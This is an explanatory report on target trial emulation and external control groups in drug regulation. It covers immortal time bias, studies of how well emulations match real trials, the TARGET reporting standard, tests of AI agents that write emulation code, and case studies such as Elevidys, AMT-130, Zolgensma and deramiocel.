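A regulator can compare survival figures from different sponsors only if they measure the same thing. One sponsor may count survival from diagnosis and another from the start of treatment, or one may leave out patients who were too ill for chemotherapy. Target trial emulation makes such choices explicit. The analyst writes down the randomised trial that would have answered the question (the target trial), then imitates each part of it with existing data.

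### The protocol of an imaginary trial

*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) divides the protocol into seven parts: eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up, outcome, causal contrast and analysis plan. The causal contrast is the effect the analyst wants to estimate. It may be an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not people kept taking it. It may also be a per-protocol effect, which is the effect there would have been if everyone had kept to the assigned treatment.

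Their example is the effect of hormone therapy on the risk of breast cancer over five years. The target trial would enrol women who had recently gone through menopause, had never had cancer and had not used hormones for two years. It would randomly assign them to start the therapy or stay off it. To imitate this with insurance claims, the analyst finds women who met the criteria and compares those who started therapy at that point with those who did not, adjusting for the recorded differences. This adjustment replaces random assignment, so it works only if exchangeability holds.

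Writing the protocol first shows the analyst which parts of the trial the data cannot reproduce. Suppose the trial would exclude women whose mammogram showed calcium deposits, but the claims data show only that someone paid for a mammogram. The analyst then has to emulate a trial that admits those women and ask whether it still answers a useful question. The target also has to be an unblinded trial under ordinary conditions, because patients in routine care know what they are taking.

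Eligibility also cannot depend on anything that happens after follow-up begins, because a real trial could not use that information to enrol people. Some early studies of hormone therapy compared women already taking it with women who never had. No trial could have made that comparison, because researchers cannot randomly assign someone to have been taking a drug for years. The therapy raises the risk of heart disease soon after a woman starts it, so the most susceptible women may already have fallen ill and left the group of current users, which Hernán and Robins think helped to hide the harm.

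### A cancer drug compared with hospital records

Suppose a sponsor gives a new drug to 120 people with advanced lung cancer that has grown despite earlier treatment, and takes its controls from hospital records. Zhu and colleagues explain that both sources then have to line up with the target trial as well as with each other. The protocol might look like this:

| Part | Target trial | Imitation with the sponsor's data |
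|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults whose advanced lung cancer grew after at least one course of treatment and who can look after themselves | Trial staff checked the 120 patients; the analyst applies the same criteria to hospital records from the same region and years |
| Treatment strategies | Start the new drug, or start standard chemotherapy | The 120 patients; hospital patients who started standard chemotherapy |
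| Assignment | By chance | The analyst adjusts for age, spread of the cancer, earlier treatment and general health |
| Follow-up | One year from assignment | One year from the first dose, in both groups |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | Trial follow-up; hospital records linked to a death register |
| Causal contrast | Difference in one-year survival by assigned treatment, even if patients later stop or switch | The same difference, for patients like the 120 |
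| Analysis | Compare survival in the two groups | Weight the controls to resemble the 120, then compare |

The sponsor could bias almost any of these rows in its favour. Suppose the trial accepted only patients with a normal kidney test in the previous month, and many hospital patients had no such test. The analyst could drop the requirement for the controls, which would let in patients too sick for the trial. Or the analyst could keep only controls with a normal test, but doctors may have ordered those tests because they were already worried about the patients. Either choice could make the drug look better than it is.

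It is hard to start follow-up at equivalent points for treated patients and controls. A hospital patient may go through several courses of chemotherapy and be eligible at the start of each. Hernán and Robins accept starting follow-up at the first eligible time, at a random one, or at all of them with a suitable correction to the margin of error. Using each patient's last course would be a serious mistake, since nobody knew at the time that it would be the last, and often it was the last because the patient died. Screening can also bias the comparison, because some patients deteriorate while trial staff are screening them and never get the drug. If the controls' follow-up began when their doctors decided on chemotherapy, it would include early deaths of a kind that screening had removed from the trial.

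Zhu and colleagues allow the comparison to use a different outcome from the sponsor's own trial if it adds something. The trial may have measured tumour shrinkage, but death is a safer outcome to compare here because hospitals and trials scan tumours on different schedules. The causal contrast also matters because some controls will switch to another drug within the year. Under the contrast in the table, they still count after switching. To estimate a per-protocol effect, the analyst would stop following them when they switched and give more weight to similar patients who did not. Either effect is legitimate to estimate, but the sponsor should choose one before it sees the results.

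*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, which compared an analysis of Swedish heart registry data with a randomised trial, says that the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation is how patients are assigned to treatment. That is reasonable when both groups come from the same records. But in a single-arm trial with an external control, different people recorded the two groups' data under different rules, so the sponsor also has to show that the measurements are comparable.

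### When follow-up starts

Time zero is when a patient meets the eligibility criteria, is assigned a treatment and begins follow-up. If these happen at different times, a useless drug can appear to save lives even when the groups are otherwise identical.

Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients with a cancer, and 200 die within three months. Of the 800 survivors, 400 then start a useless drug and 400 never do. A quarter of each group dies in the next nine months.

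| Group | Deaths counted from diagnosis | Deaths counted from month three |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Never treated | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

When mortality is measured from diagnosis, the drug appears to halve it, with a p-value far below one in a trillion. But the analyst grouped patients at diagnosis by whether they started the drug three months later. Patients had to survive those three months to start the drug, so all 200 early deaths were counted in the untreated group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Adjusting for age or severity would not help, because the bias can arise even if the two groups were exactly alike at diagnosis.

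The simplest remedy is to start counting at month three for everybody. If the regulator wants to know about survival from diagnosis, the target trial can instead compare "start the drug within three months" with "never start it". During those three months a patient's record fits both strategies. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, recommend copying each such patient and putting one copy in each group. The 200 early deaths then count in both groups. At month three the analyst stops following any copy whose patient did not follow that group's strategy. This leaves 400 copies in each group, and the analyst counts each one twice to represent all 800 survivors. A quarter of those 800 die by the end of the year, which adds 200 deaths to the 200 early ones, so mortality at one year is 400 out of 1,000,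 or 40%, in both groups.

A single-arm trial can have the same fault. If the sponsor enrols 400 people who have already survived three months and compares them with 1,000 untreated registry patients counted from diagnosis, one-year mortality will be 25% in the trial and 40% in the registry. The useless drug will appear to reduce mortality by 15 percentage points.

Such mistakes are common in published research. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of the observational studies it covered. They also describe a Swedish registry study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation and the trial both found almost no difference in mortality, with hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97. Conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the direction of the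 association.

### How closely emulations match real trials

Correct timing does not guarantee a correct answer, so researchers have also emulated real trials. The best-known attempt is RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using three US insurance-claims databases. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. Most of the trials concerned diabetes, blood clots, heart disease or lung disease. Only one involved cancer drugs, and it measured their effects on the heart.

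The team chose trials that looked feasible to emulate. For each one, it translated the protocol into insurance codes and checked that the databases covered enough patients and recorded the important confounders. It then registered the plan publicly before comparing outcomes between treatments. The team matched patients who were starting one drug with similar patients starting the other, using more than 100 recorded characteristics. In the emulation of LEADER, a diabetes trial, the unadjusted rate of cardiovascular events was 43% lower among patients taking the drug. After matching, it was 18% lower, close to the 13% reduction in the trial itself.

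After seeing the results, the team divided the emulations into 16 close and 16 loose ones, based on how well the claims data could reproduce each trial's design.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | Close | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
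| Same conclusion in full | 56% | 75% | 38% |
| Emulated estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Regulators should pay attention to the third row. Many of the trials were designed to show only that a drug was no worse than the alternative. The team counted an emulation as partly agreeing with the trial if it met that standard, even if it also suggested that the drug was better. A regulator deciding whether a drug works would call that result a false positive.

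A high correlation is also weak evidence about any single drug. On average the emulations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable, but the differences between individual emulations and their trials were large. The 95% range of those differences implies that if a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80, its emulation could give anything from about 0.54 (a very large benefit) to 1.17 (a harm). Chance in both the trials and the emulations explains some of that spread.

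The loose emulations often failed for identifiable reasons. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their usual treatment on entry, which may have made some of them temporarily worse. Few patients in ordinary care stop treatment that way. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85 and the emulation's was 1.13, both statistically significant but in opposite directions. In three other trials, patients started heart drugs in hospital. Insurance claims do not record drugs given in hospital, so the emulations had to begin after discharge, which excluded everyone who had died in hospital.

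The figure of 0.93 for close emulations is probably too high, because the team defined closeness after it knew the results. One criterion was whether the drug took a long time to work, which the team judged from the trials' published curves. A regulator with no randomised trial to look at could not apply that criterion.

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues is broader, and its results are less impressive. It covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met RCT-DUPLICATE's criteria for close emulation. This supports the view that a faithful design matters, although the review includes most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. But the design features in the final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in disagreement, so a regulator could not use them to work out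 which emulations were wrong.

Nearly all of these emulations were completed after the trial's results were public. (The review says all of them were, apparently overlooking two in RCT-DUPLICATE that the team completed beforehand; both agreed well with the trials.) An analyst who knows the trial's result can steer the emulation towards it, even unintentionally, and may not publish one that disagrees. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of 16 comparisons in which studies of routine health data appeared before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects. Poor design may explain this, since they were not explicit emulations. But a regulator judging a single-arm trial, like those researchers, has no randomised result to compare against.

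### The TARGET statement

Readers can check an emulation only if the paper describes it properly, and many papers have not. A 2023 review of 200 emulations found that 57% did not describe the protocol of the target trial and its emulation. In September 2025 the medical journals JAMA and The BMJ published a reporting standard called TARGET, set out in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues developed its 21 items through a survey and a three-day meeting of 18 experts, then tried out the draft on 108 people.

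The central requirement is to report each part of the target trial alongside its emulation. Authors should state which codes define each diagnosis, how they sorted patients into treatment groups, when follow-up started and which assumptions replace randomisation. They should also report how many patients they considered and excluded, how much data was missing, and what happened when they varied their choices. Other items cover registration, access to data and code, funding and conflicts of interest.

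TARGET is a reporting standard, and Cashin and colleagues warn that they did not design it to measure bias or quality. A sponsor could complete all 21 items for a badly biased study. TARGET is also meant for observational studies, so the sponsor of a single-arm trial would have to adapt it by describing separately how each source measured eligibility, treatment and outcome.

Under the guideline, authors should avoid the phrase "emulated trial" in case readers mistake the study for a randomised one. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The objection about blinding is weaker when the target trial is unblinded, but the one about random assignment is sound, and "approximation" would be a more honest word on the front page of a submission.

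### Emulations by AI agents

Much of the work in an emulation is turning a protocol into database code, and developers are handing this part to AI. An early system, *TRIALSCOPE* (2023), used language models to convert medical records into structured patient histories. Other components then used these histories to select patients and simulate a trial. Newer systems write and run the database code themselves.

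In the most detailed test so far, *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, gave a language-model agent 24 study protocols to carry out in each of four synthetic databases. For each protocol, the agent had to produce five linked results, including which patients qualified, which group they belonged to, when their follow-up began and how many patients each criterion removed. A run counted as correct only if all five matched the reference answers.

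In the three harder kinds of database, the agent got everything right in 137 of 144 runs (95.1%) when the software gave it the relevant local instructions at each step. An instruction might explain how to tell a drug that a doctor ordered from one that a nurse actually gave. The agent succeeded in 60.4% of runs when it had to search the same instructions itself, and in none when it had only a description of the database. The main difficulty was therefore knowing how a particular hospital keeps its records, which an outside reviewer is also unlikely to know.

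Code that runs without an error message can still select the wrong patients. Li and colleagues adapted two earlier systems and tested them on the largest database. One produced working code in 41 of 48 runs but a fully correct result in only one. The other produced working code in 23 runs and a fully correct result in none. Many of their programs returned no patients, which is an obvious mistake. Other mistakes are harder to see, such as linking records to the wrong person or treating a prescription as proof that the patient took the drug. A group can also have the right number of patients but contain the wrong people or the wrong start dates, so a regulator should check individual records as well as totals.

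Some corrections caused new errors. Midway through each run, the researchers clarified one requirement and let the agent revise its work. Across all four databases, the revisions turned 19 of the 192 runs from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. So if a sponsor fixes one problem at a regulator's request, somebody should recheck the whole patient selection.

The agent performed worse on real requests. In 13 past studies at the Mayo Clinic, the agent with instructions found 60.7% of the data tables that human analysts had used, compared with 26.6% without instructions. This comparison is less clear-cut because doctors had revised their requests along the way, which made the analysts' code an imperfect answer key.

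Studies of older models found similar weaknesses. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to reconstruct the designs of 46 real drug studies. The best combination of model and prompt typically scored 4 out of 5 on design questions for one group of protocols. But when the models had to supply the database codes for drugs and diagnoses, the best agreement with the protocols was 28.6%. Early mistakes also seemed to carry over into later answers. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o tried to reproduce published Alzheimer's studies. They guessed who belonged in each study from variable names instead of applying the original papers' eligibility criteria.

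Today's models are much stronger, so those percentages are out of date. The Mayo Clinic result suggests that a good agent with good local instructions can carry out a fixed protocol reliably, at least in synthetic data. But the main test ended once the agent had selected the patients and set their start dates. It did not evaluate whether the protocol was sensible or whether the data recorded the right confounders, and if the protocol is biased, the answer will be too, even when the agent follows it perfectly.

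### What a regulator can do with the protocol

An explicit protocol lets a regulator dispute one decision at a time. If the sponsor of the lung-cancer drug started follow-up of the controls at their last course of chemotherapy, the reviewer can see this in the follow-up row and ask the sponsor to redo the analysis from the first course. Without the protocol, the reviewer might see only a hazard ratio and a statement that the groups were "comparable". The protocol can also show that the data are not good enough. Yang and colleagues would reject external data if time zero is unclear, if confounders or outcomes are missing or unvalidated, or if the outcome itself influenced what people recorded.

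A protocol cannot correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. If the records did not show severity, the useless drug tested on mostly mild cases would still appear to have a 16-point benefit, even under a flawless protocol.

RCT-DUPLICATE appears to contain a real example of this. Three of its trials compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found no effect on cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 0.98 to 1.02. Insurance databases have no placebo group, so the team used patients starting an older, much cheaper drug that it expected to have no effect on those events. The emulations gave hazard ratios of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, all statistically significant. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected some bias because patients on the cheaper drug probably differed in income and social circumstances, which insurance claims record poorly. Registered protocols and matching on more than 100 characteristics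 did not remove the bias.

The method also does not make an interested analyst neutral. If each of the seven parts leaves only two defensible options, the sponsor can choose from 128 protocols and could report any of them in full compliance with TARGET. An AI agent makes it easy to try them all before registering one. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did not look at outcomes by treatment until it had registered each plan, but a sponsor that draws its controls from an old registry may have known for years how those patients fared. A regulator would be better protected if it agreed the protocol with the sponsor before the sponsor obtained the controls' outcomes, or if someone with no stake in the drug held the data until the protocol was agreed.

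Yang and colleagues conclude that emulation cannot provide the main evidence for a drug when a randomised trial is feasible and ethical. A prespecified emulation can support such a trial, but one that was not prespecified is only exploratory. For rare or severe diseases where randomisation is impossible, they would accept a prespecified external comparison as the main evidence if doctors know the untreated course of the disease well and the effect is too large for any plausible bias to explain. A treatment that enabled babies with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy to sit unaided would meet that test, but a 15-percentage-point difference in one-year survival from lung cancer would not, because a three-month error in time zero can produce a difference that large.

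## Cases in which external controls misled, or might have

An external control has misled people only if they relied on it when making a decision and better evidence later contradicted it. A weak comparison that the regulator disregarded therefore does not count, and a refusal to approve a drug does not prove that the comparison was wrong. Few drug approvals are clear cases by this definition. That is only mildly reassuring, because the better evidence usually has to come from a randomised trial, and once a drug for a fatal disease is on sale, few patients will join a trial in which they might not receive it.

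### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith searched the medical literature for treatments tested both in randomised trials and against historical controls, meaning patients from earlier years. They found six, including coronary surgery and anticoagulants after a heart attack. The new treatment did better in 44 of 56 historical comparisons (79%) but in only 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients fared about equally well under both designs, and the gap arose because historical controls did worse than randomised controls. Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics, where possible, hardly changed the result.

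Some of the randomised trials were too small to detect a real benefit, so those percentages probably exaggerate how often the historical comparisons were wrong. The percentages also describe published research rather than decisions. The clearest case of a decision that went wrong is high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. Doctors removed some of a woman's bone marrow or blood stem cells, gave her chemotherapy at doses that would otherwise have destroyed her marrow, then returned the cells.

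In 1993, William Peters and colleagues reported on 85 women who had high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer that had reached ten or more lymph nodes. After two and a half years, 72% were alive without a relapse, compared with 38% to 52% of apparently similar women in earlier trials of ordinary chemotherapy. Patients sued insurers that refused to pay for the treatment, some states required coverage, and more than 30,000 American women had it before randomised trials settled whether it worked.

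Peters also led one of those trials, which compared the high dose with a moderate dose of the same drugs in 785 women. At five years, 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the moderate-dose group were free of relapse, a difference chance could easily explain. Overall survival was 71% in both groups, and the high-dose treatment killed 33 women. In women whose cancer had spread to other organs, a separate trial found three-year survival of 32% with the high dose and 38% with conventional treatment.

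The moderate-dose group shows where the earlier comparison went wrong. These women did better at five years than the historical controls had done at two and a half. The treatment may account for part of that improvement, since the moderate dose was not the old treatment. But women had to be fit to enter a high-dose trial, and doctors excluded anyone in whom scans or marrow biopsies found hidden cancer. The historical controls still included women with such hidden cancer.

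This case meets both parts of the definition. It misled doctors, patients, insurers, courts and legislators, but no regulator had to judge the comparison, because the drugs were already on the market and the FDA does not approve medical procedures.

### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most stop walking by their early teens, but some stop years before others. Eteplirsen, a drug from the American company Sarepta, makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene called exon 51. In about one boy in eight, this lets the cells make a shortened version of the protein.

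Sarepta's argument that eteplirsen helped boys walk was based on data from 12 patients. Four of them took a placebo for the first 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. Sarepta compared them with 13 untreated boys from Italian and Belgian registries and found that after three years the treated boys walked 151 metres further in six minutes.

The difference is large, but how far a boy walks depends on his effort and the encouragement he gets, and somebody has to decide when he can no longer attempt the test. Steroid treatment and physiotherapy could also have differed between the groups. In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the comparison did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked.

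The FDA approved eteplirsen five months later over the objections of its own reviewers, but on a different basis. It granted accelerated approval because dystrophin in the boys' muscles had risen, in one group of patients from an average of 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. The EMA, which had much the same evidence, refused the drug in 2018.

Golodirsen and casimersen work in the same way on exons 53 and 45, and the FDA approved both based on dystrophin levels. Sarepta tested both drugs in one randomised, placebo-controlled trial, ESSENCE. After 96 weeks, treated boys climbed four steps faster than boys on placebo, by 0.06 steps per second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.309) and the trial missed its primary endpoint.

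ESSENCE weakens the reasoning common to all three approvals, that such a small rise in dystrophin is reasonably likely to help. It does not directly refute eteplirsen, because it tested other drugs in boys with other mutations, who may decline at a different pace and produce a different amount of dystrophin. Its p-value of 0.309 is also compatible with a small benefit from the drugs it tested. Eteplirsen meets neither part of the definition, because its approval formally rested on the surrogate and no better evidence has contradicted the walking comparison.

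Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, which delivers a gene for a miniature dystrophin, comes closer. In 2022 the company pooled data on 52 treated boys from three studies and compared them with external controls. After one year the treated boys scored 2.4 points higher (p < 0.0001) on a 34-point scale, on which assessors rate 17 movements such as standing up and hopping. The FDA granted accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds in June 2023, again based on the protein.

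The results of EMBARK, a randomised trial in 125 boys aged four to seven, came four months later. The one-year difference on the same scale was 0.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.74 and a p-value of 0.24. The difference in the external comparison was 2.4 points, which is outside that interval. The boys in the two studies were not identical in age or condition, but the most likely explanation is that the external controls had made the therapy look several times better than it was.

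The FDA nevertheless widened the approval in 2024. Peter Marks, a senior official, overruled the agency's reviewers, citing improvements in secondary measures such as the time a boy takes to get up from the floor. In 2025, after two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure, the agency restricted the therapy to patients who can still walk.

Randomised evidence contradicted the external control for Elevidys, but the original decision had not depended on that control. By then everyone in EMBARK's placebo group had received the therapy, so Sarepta had no randomised controls for later years. It went back to external controls and reported an advantage of about 2.9 points after two years. The effect may really have grown, or the old bias may have returned, and EMBARK can no longer be used to determine which.

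### AMT-130 and Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually takes away control of movement, then thinking and independence. uniQure's AMT-130 is a gene therapy intended to reduce production of the protein that causes the disease. Surgeons infuse it deep into the brain in an operation that takes 14 to 18 hours, according to *uniQure Topline Results* (2025), a meeting report from the European Huntington's Disease Network (EHDN).

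The programme began with a randomised control group. In the American study, 16 patients received AMT-130 at a high or low dose and ten had a sham operation, as uniQure (2026) described when it applied for approval. But the ethics board allowed the sham comparison to last only a year, after which four of those ten crossed over to treatment. The European study had no sham group. uniQure therefore needed an external control for any comparison beyond a year.

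The external control group came from Enroll-HD, a long-running observational study of people with Huntington's disease. Analysts used each person's recorded characteristics to estimate a propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the treated group, and matched treated patients to Enroll-HD participants with similar scores. The European Huntington's Disease Network (EHDN) reports that the groups matched well on age, on a score combining age with the length of the genetic fault, and on tests of movement, thinking and daily function.

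In September 2025 uniQure announced three-year results for 12 patients given the high dose of AMT-130, its gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The main measure, cUHDRS, combines movement, thinking and daily function, and falls as the disease advances. Treated patients lost 0.38 points and the controls lost 1.52 (CGTLive, 2025), which the company described as a 75% slowing of the disease. On Total Functional Capacity, which covers the ability to work, handle money and look after oneself, the slowing was 60%. There were 940 controls, according to *AMT-130 Huntington's Disease Gene Therapy*, a conference abstract.

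#### The FDA's changes of position

EHDN says the FDA approved the written plan for this comparison before uniQure closed the database. But late in 2025 the company announced that it believed the agency "no longer agrees" that the comparison might serve as the main evidence. HDBuzz, a news site written by Huntington's researchers, pointed out that the data had not changed. In March 2026 the agency asked for more data, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*.

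Then the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left, as did Vinay Prasad, who had run the centre that reviews gene therapies. In June the agency reversed itself again. According to uniQure (2026), officials now said that three-year data from 12 patients would be acceptable as the primary basis for accelerated approval. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, reported that some analysts took this as a sign of more flexible leadership.

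The agency had therefore changed its mind twice about the same 12 patients. This is a good reason to leave regulators' verdicts out of the definition of "misled", since a change of leadership can alter what a regulator will accept even though it has no effect on how those patients would have fared without the surgery.

#### Two control groups from one registry

On 29 September 2026, four weeks after applying for approval, uniQure published four-year results. It had also updated the external control, which now contained 1,337 matched people.

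| High-dose patients | Control dataset | Change in treated | Change in controls | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at 36 months (2025) | Older | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
| 15 at 36 months | Updated | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 12 at 48 months | Updated | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |
| 12 at 48 months | Older | −0.90 | about −1.94 | 54% | 0.041 |

(The control figure in the last row follows from the reported slowing of 53.5%, assuming the same change in the treated patients.)

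At 48 months, the benefit is statistically significant with the older control but not with the updated one, although the treated patients are the same and both sets of controls come from the same registry. Working back from the p-values gives a benefit of 0.7 points with the updated control (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 1.7) and 1.0 with the older control (just above zero to 2.0). The intervals overlap almost completely, and both are consistent with a large benefit or almost none, even though only one result meets the conventional threshold for significance.

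uniQure ran the analysis with the older control after seeing the result with the updated one, so it knew which dataset made the therapy look better. Choosing between them on that basis would be outcome-dependent selection. But uniQure also gave a reason for distrusting the updated control, which it calls survivor bias. By 48 months, 53% of the control data were missing, and the people who had stopped attending had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. The remaining controls would then be unusually healthy, which would hide part of the therapy's benefit.

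#### Does survivor bias explain the weaker result?

Several figures support the company. The updated controls lost an average of 0.46 points a year over the first three years and only 0.22 in the fourth. Huntington's disease does not normally slow down, so the mix of patients being measured probably changed. The gap between the two control datasets also grew, from 0.13 points at 36 months to about 0.33 at 48, as it would if dropout were distorting one more than the other. It is less clear why dropout would distort the newer data more than older data from the same registry.

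The low-dose patients provide better support. They had the same operation, and the American study assigned doses at random. After four years the low-dose patients had lost 1.94 points, compared with 0.91 for the high-dose patients in that analysis. If the low dose does nothing, the low-dose patients are a fairer control group than the registry. Their decline matches the older control's almost exactly, though with 12 patients in each group, the match could be a coincidence. The low dose could also slow or speed the decline.

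But survivor bias among the controls cannot explain why the treated patients' loss grew from 0.38 points at three years to 0.90 at four. That is 0.52 points in one year, slightly more than either control group lost in an average year before dropout became severe. When uniQure kept the older control throughout, the estimated slowing still fell from 75% to 54%, so the switch to the updated dataset accounts for only about a third of the drop from 75% to 44%.

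A rough calculation shows how much the missing controls could matter. Suppose the reported loss of 1.61 points covers only the 47% of controls with data. For the full group to have lost 1.94 points, as in the older control, the missing 53% would have had to decline about 40% faster than those who remained, which is plausible if they had become too ill to attend. To restore the 75% slowing, they would have had to decline more than three times as fast as those who remained, which is implausible.

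Other measures disagree about the fourth year. On TFC the treated patients hardly changed, losing 0.36 points by year three and 0.37 by year four, and the benefit was still 61% with the updated control. But neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, went from 6% below its starting level to 4% above it. Untreated patients at this stage see a rise of about 10% a year, so the level after four years was still far lower than expected, even though it had begun to rise at something like the usual pace. (The two measurements cover slightly different patients.)

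Survivor bias therefore probably explains some of the difference between the two control groups but little of the fall from the 2025 result. The data are consistent with a therapy that roughly halves the decline over four years, but also with one that slows it much less.

#### What neither control can settle

Better follow-up of the registry would not fix other problems. Patients knew they had undergone brain surgery, and hope can improve scores on tests of movement and thinking. Sarah Tabrizi, an investigator on the trial, told the EHDN meeting that in an earlier Huntington's trial such placebo effects had disappeared from the main measure within two years. They are therefore unlikely to explain a difference at year three, though patients in the earlier trial had not had a day-long operation, and the placebo effect of one might last longer.

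Selection is harder to dismiss. The trial admitted only patients with a minimum volume of the caudate, a part of the brain that the disease shrinks, and EHDN does not report a match on brain volume. Of two people with the same age and test scores, the one with the better preserved caudate may well decline more slowly, with or without AMT-130.

The FDA has accepted the application and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. The agency has tentatively planned a public meeting of outside advisers. British regulators also have an application. Both applications rest on the three-year results, and the American one was submitted before the four-year figures came out.

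uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, two-thirds of whom will get AMT-130 while the others receive standard care. Screening should begin before the end of 2026 and the main comparison is at three years, so an answer is unlikely before 2030. Until then nobody can say whether the external control misled anyone. If the FDA approves the therapy in May and the trial later finds no benefit, AMT-130 will become the plainest example among drug approvals.

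### Zolgensma, where an external control worked

In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, without a randomised trial. In one of the main studies, 22 babies with type 1 of the disease received the therapy. By 18 months of age, 13 had sat alone for at least 30 seconds, compared with none of the 23 untreated babies in the external control. At 14 months, 20 of the treated babies were alive without permanent ventilation, compared with six of the untreated babies.

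No plausible bias could explain why 13 of the 22 treated babies learned to sit. These babies may have had better nursing or milder disease than the controls, but even if a quarter of untreated babies could learn to sit, the chance that 13 or more out of 22 would do so is less than one in a thousand.

Later evidence agreed with the external control. In ENDEAR, a randomised trial of a different drug for the same disease, none of the 37 control babies in the final analysis learned to sit. They had modern care and close attention from trial staff, so neither of these can explain the Zolgensma babies' progress. The decision leaned heavily on an external control, and everything learned since has supported it. (The FDA found after approval that the company had submitted manipulated data from tests in mice, but it stood by the evidence from the babies.)

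The same gene therapy shows how much the reliability of external controls depends on the patients. Its maker, Novartis, ran a randomised trial of an injection into the spinal canal, with a sham procedure as the control, in patients aged two to 17, whose disease is milder and more variable. Treated patients gained 2.39 points on a 66-point movement scale, and those given the sham procedure gained 0.51. The benefit is real, but a comparison with registry patients could easily have hidden it, or shown a similar benefit where none existed.

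### Capricor's two refusals

The case of deramiocel, a treatment made from donated heart cells, at first looked like the opposite mistake, in which a regulator delays a good drug because it distrusts an external control. The developer, Capricor, applied in December 2024 to market it for heart disease in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A randomised trial, HOPE-2, had stopped recruiting after enrolling 20 of a planned 84 patients. Thirteen of them later took the drug in an extension study, and Capricor compared them with untreated patients from American hospitals.

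FDA (2026) explained in a briefing document for its advisers why it had found those comparisons "not interpretable". Ten patients had usable heart scans, and Capricor had matched them to controls on age and on ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Capricor had not matched them on irregular heartbeats, laboratory results or earlier admissions for heart failure. Heart medicines varied so much that the company could not match on them.

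The extension study also had a time-zero problem. Capricor added the heart measurements after the study had begun, so no patient had a scan from the start of the study. The company used scans from the end of HOPE-2 instead, although patients had gone about a year without treatment between the two studies. The agency refused the application in July 2025.

Five months later Capricor announced that HOPE-3, a randomised trial in 106 patients, had succeeded. According to BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*, the company reported that the therapy slowed the loss of arm function by 54% and also slowed the decline in heart function, both statistically significant results. Had that result held up, the external comparison would have been right about the direction of the effect, and the refusal would have delayed patients' access to the therapy.

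The FDA's review did not support Capricor's positive results. Under the analysis plan that the company wrote in 2022, neither arm function nor ejection fraction differed significantly between the groups. The positive results came from a plan that Capricor revised after the randomised phase ended in June 2025. The FDA had not seen the final version, which is dated 24 November, one day before the company formally learned who had received the drug.

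The FDA did not consider Capricor's plan prespecified, even though it was finished before unblinding, and the agency's reasons would apply to other trials. By the time the plan was finished, every continuing patient was openly taking deramiocel, and information about them was accumulating. Staff could also have guessed who had received the drug earlier, since 42% of treated patients had allergic-type reactions, compared with 15% of those on placebo. Two specialists were supposed to read each heart scan, with a third settling disagreements, but a fault in transferring the images left the second reader with results for only 62 of 82 patients. Capricor then relied on the first reader alone.

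The agency's advisers voted nine to three in July 2026 that the evidence was insufficient, after what AJMC (2026) called a contentious meeting about which analysis plan should apply. Capricor then submitted longer-term data and changed the proposed use from heart disease to weakness in the arms, according to the Taiwanese news report *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市* (范, 2026). These data came from patients who knew they were taking the drug.

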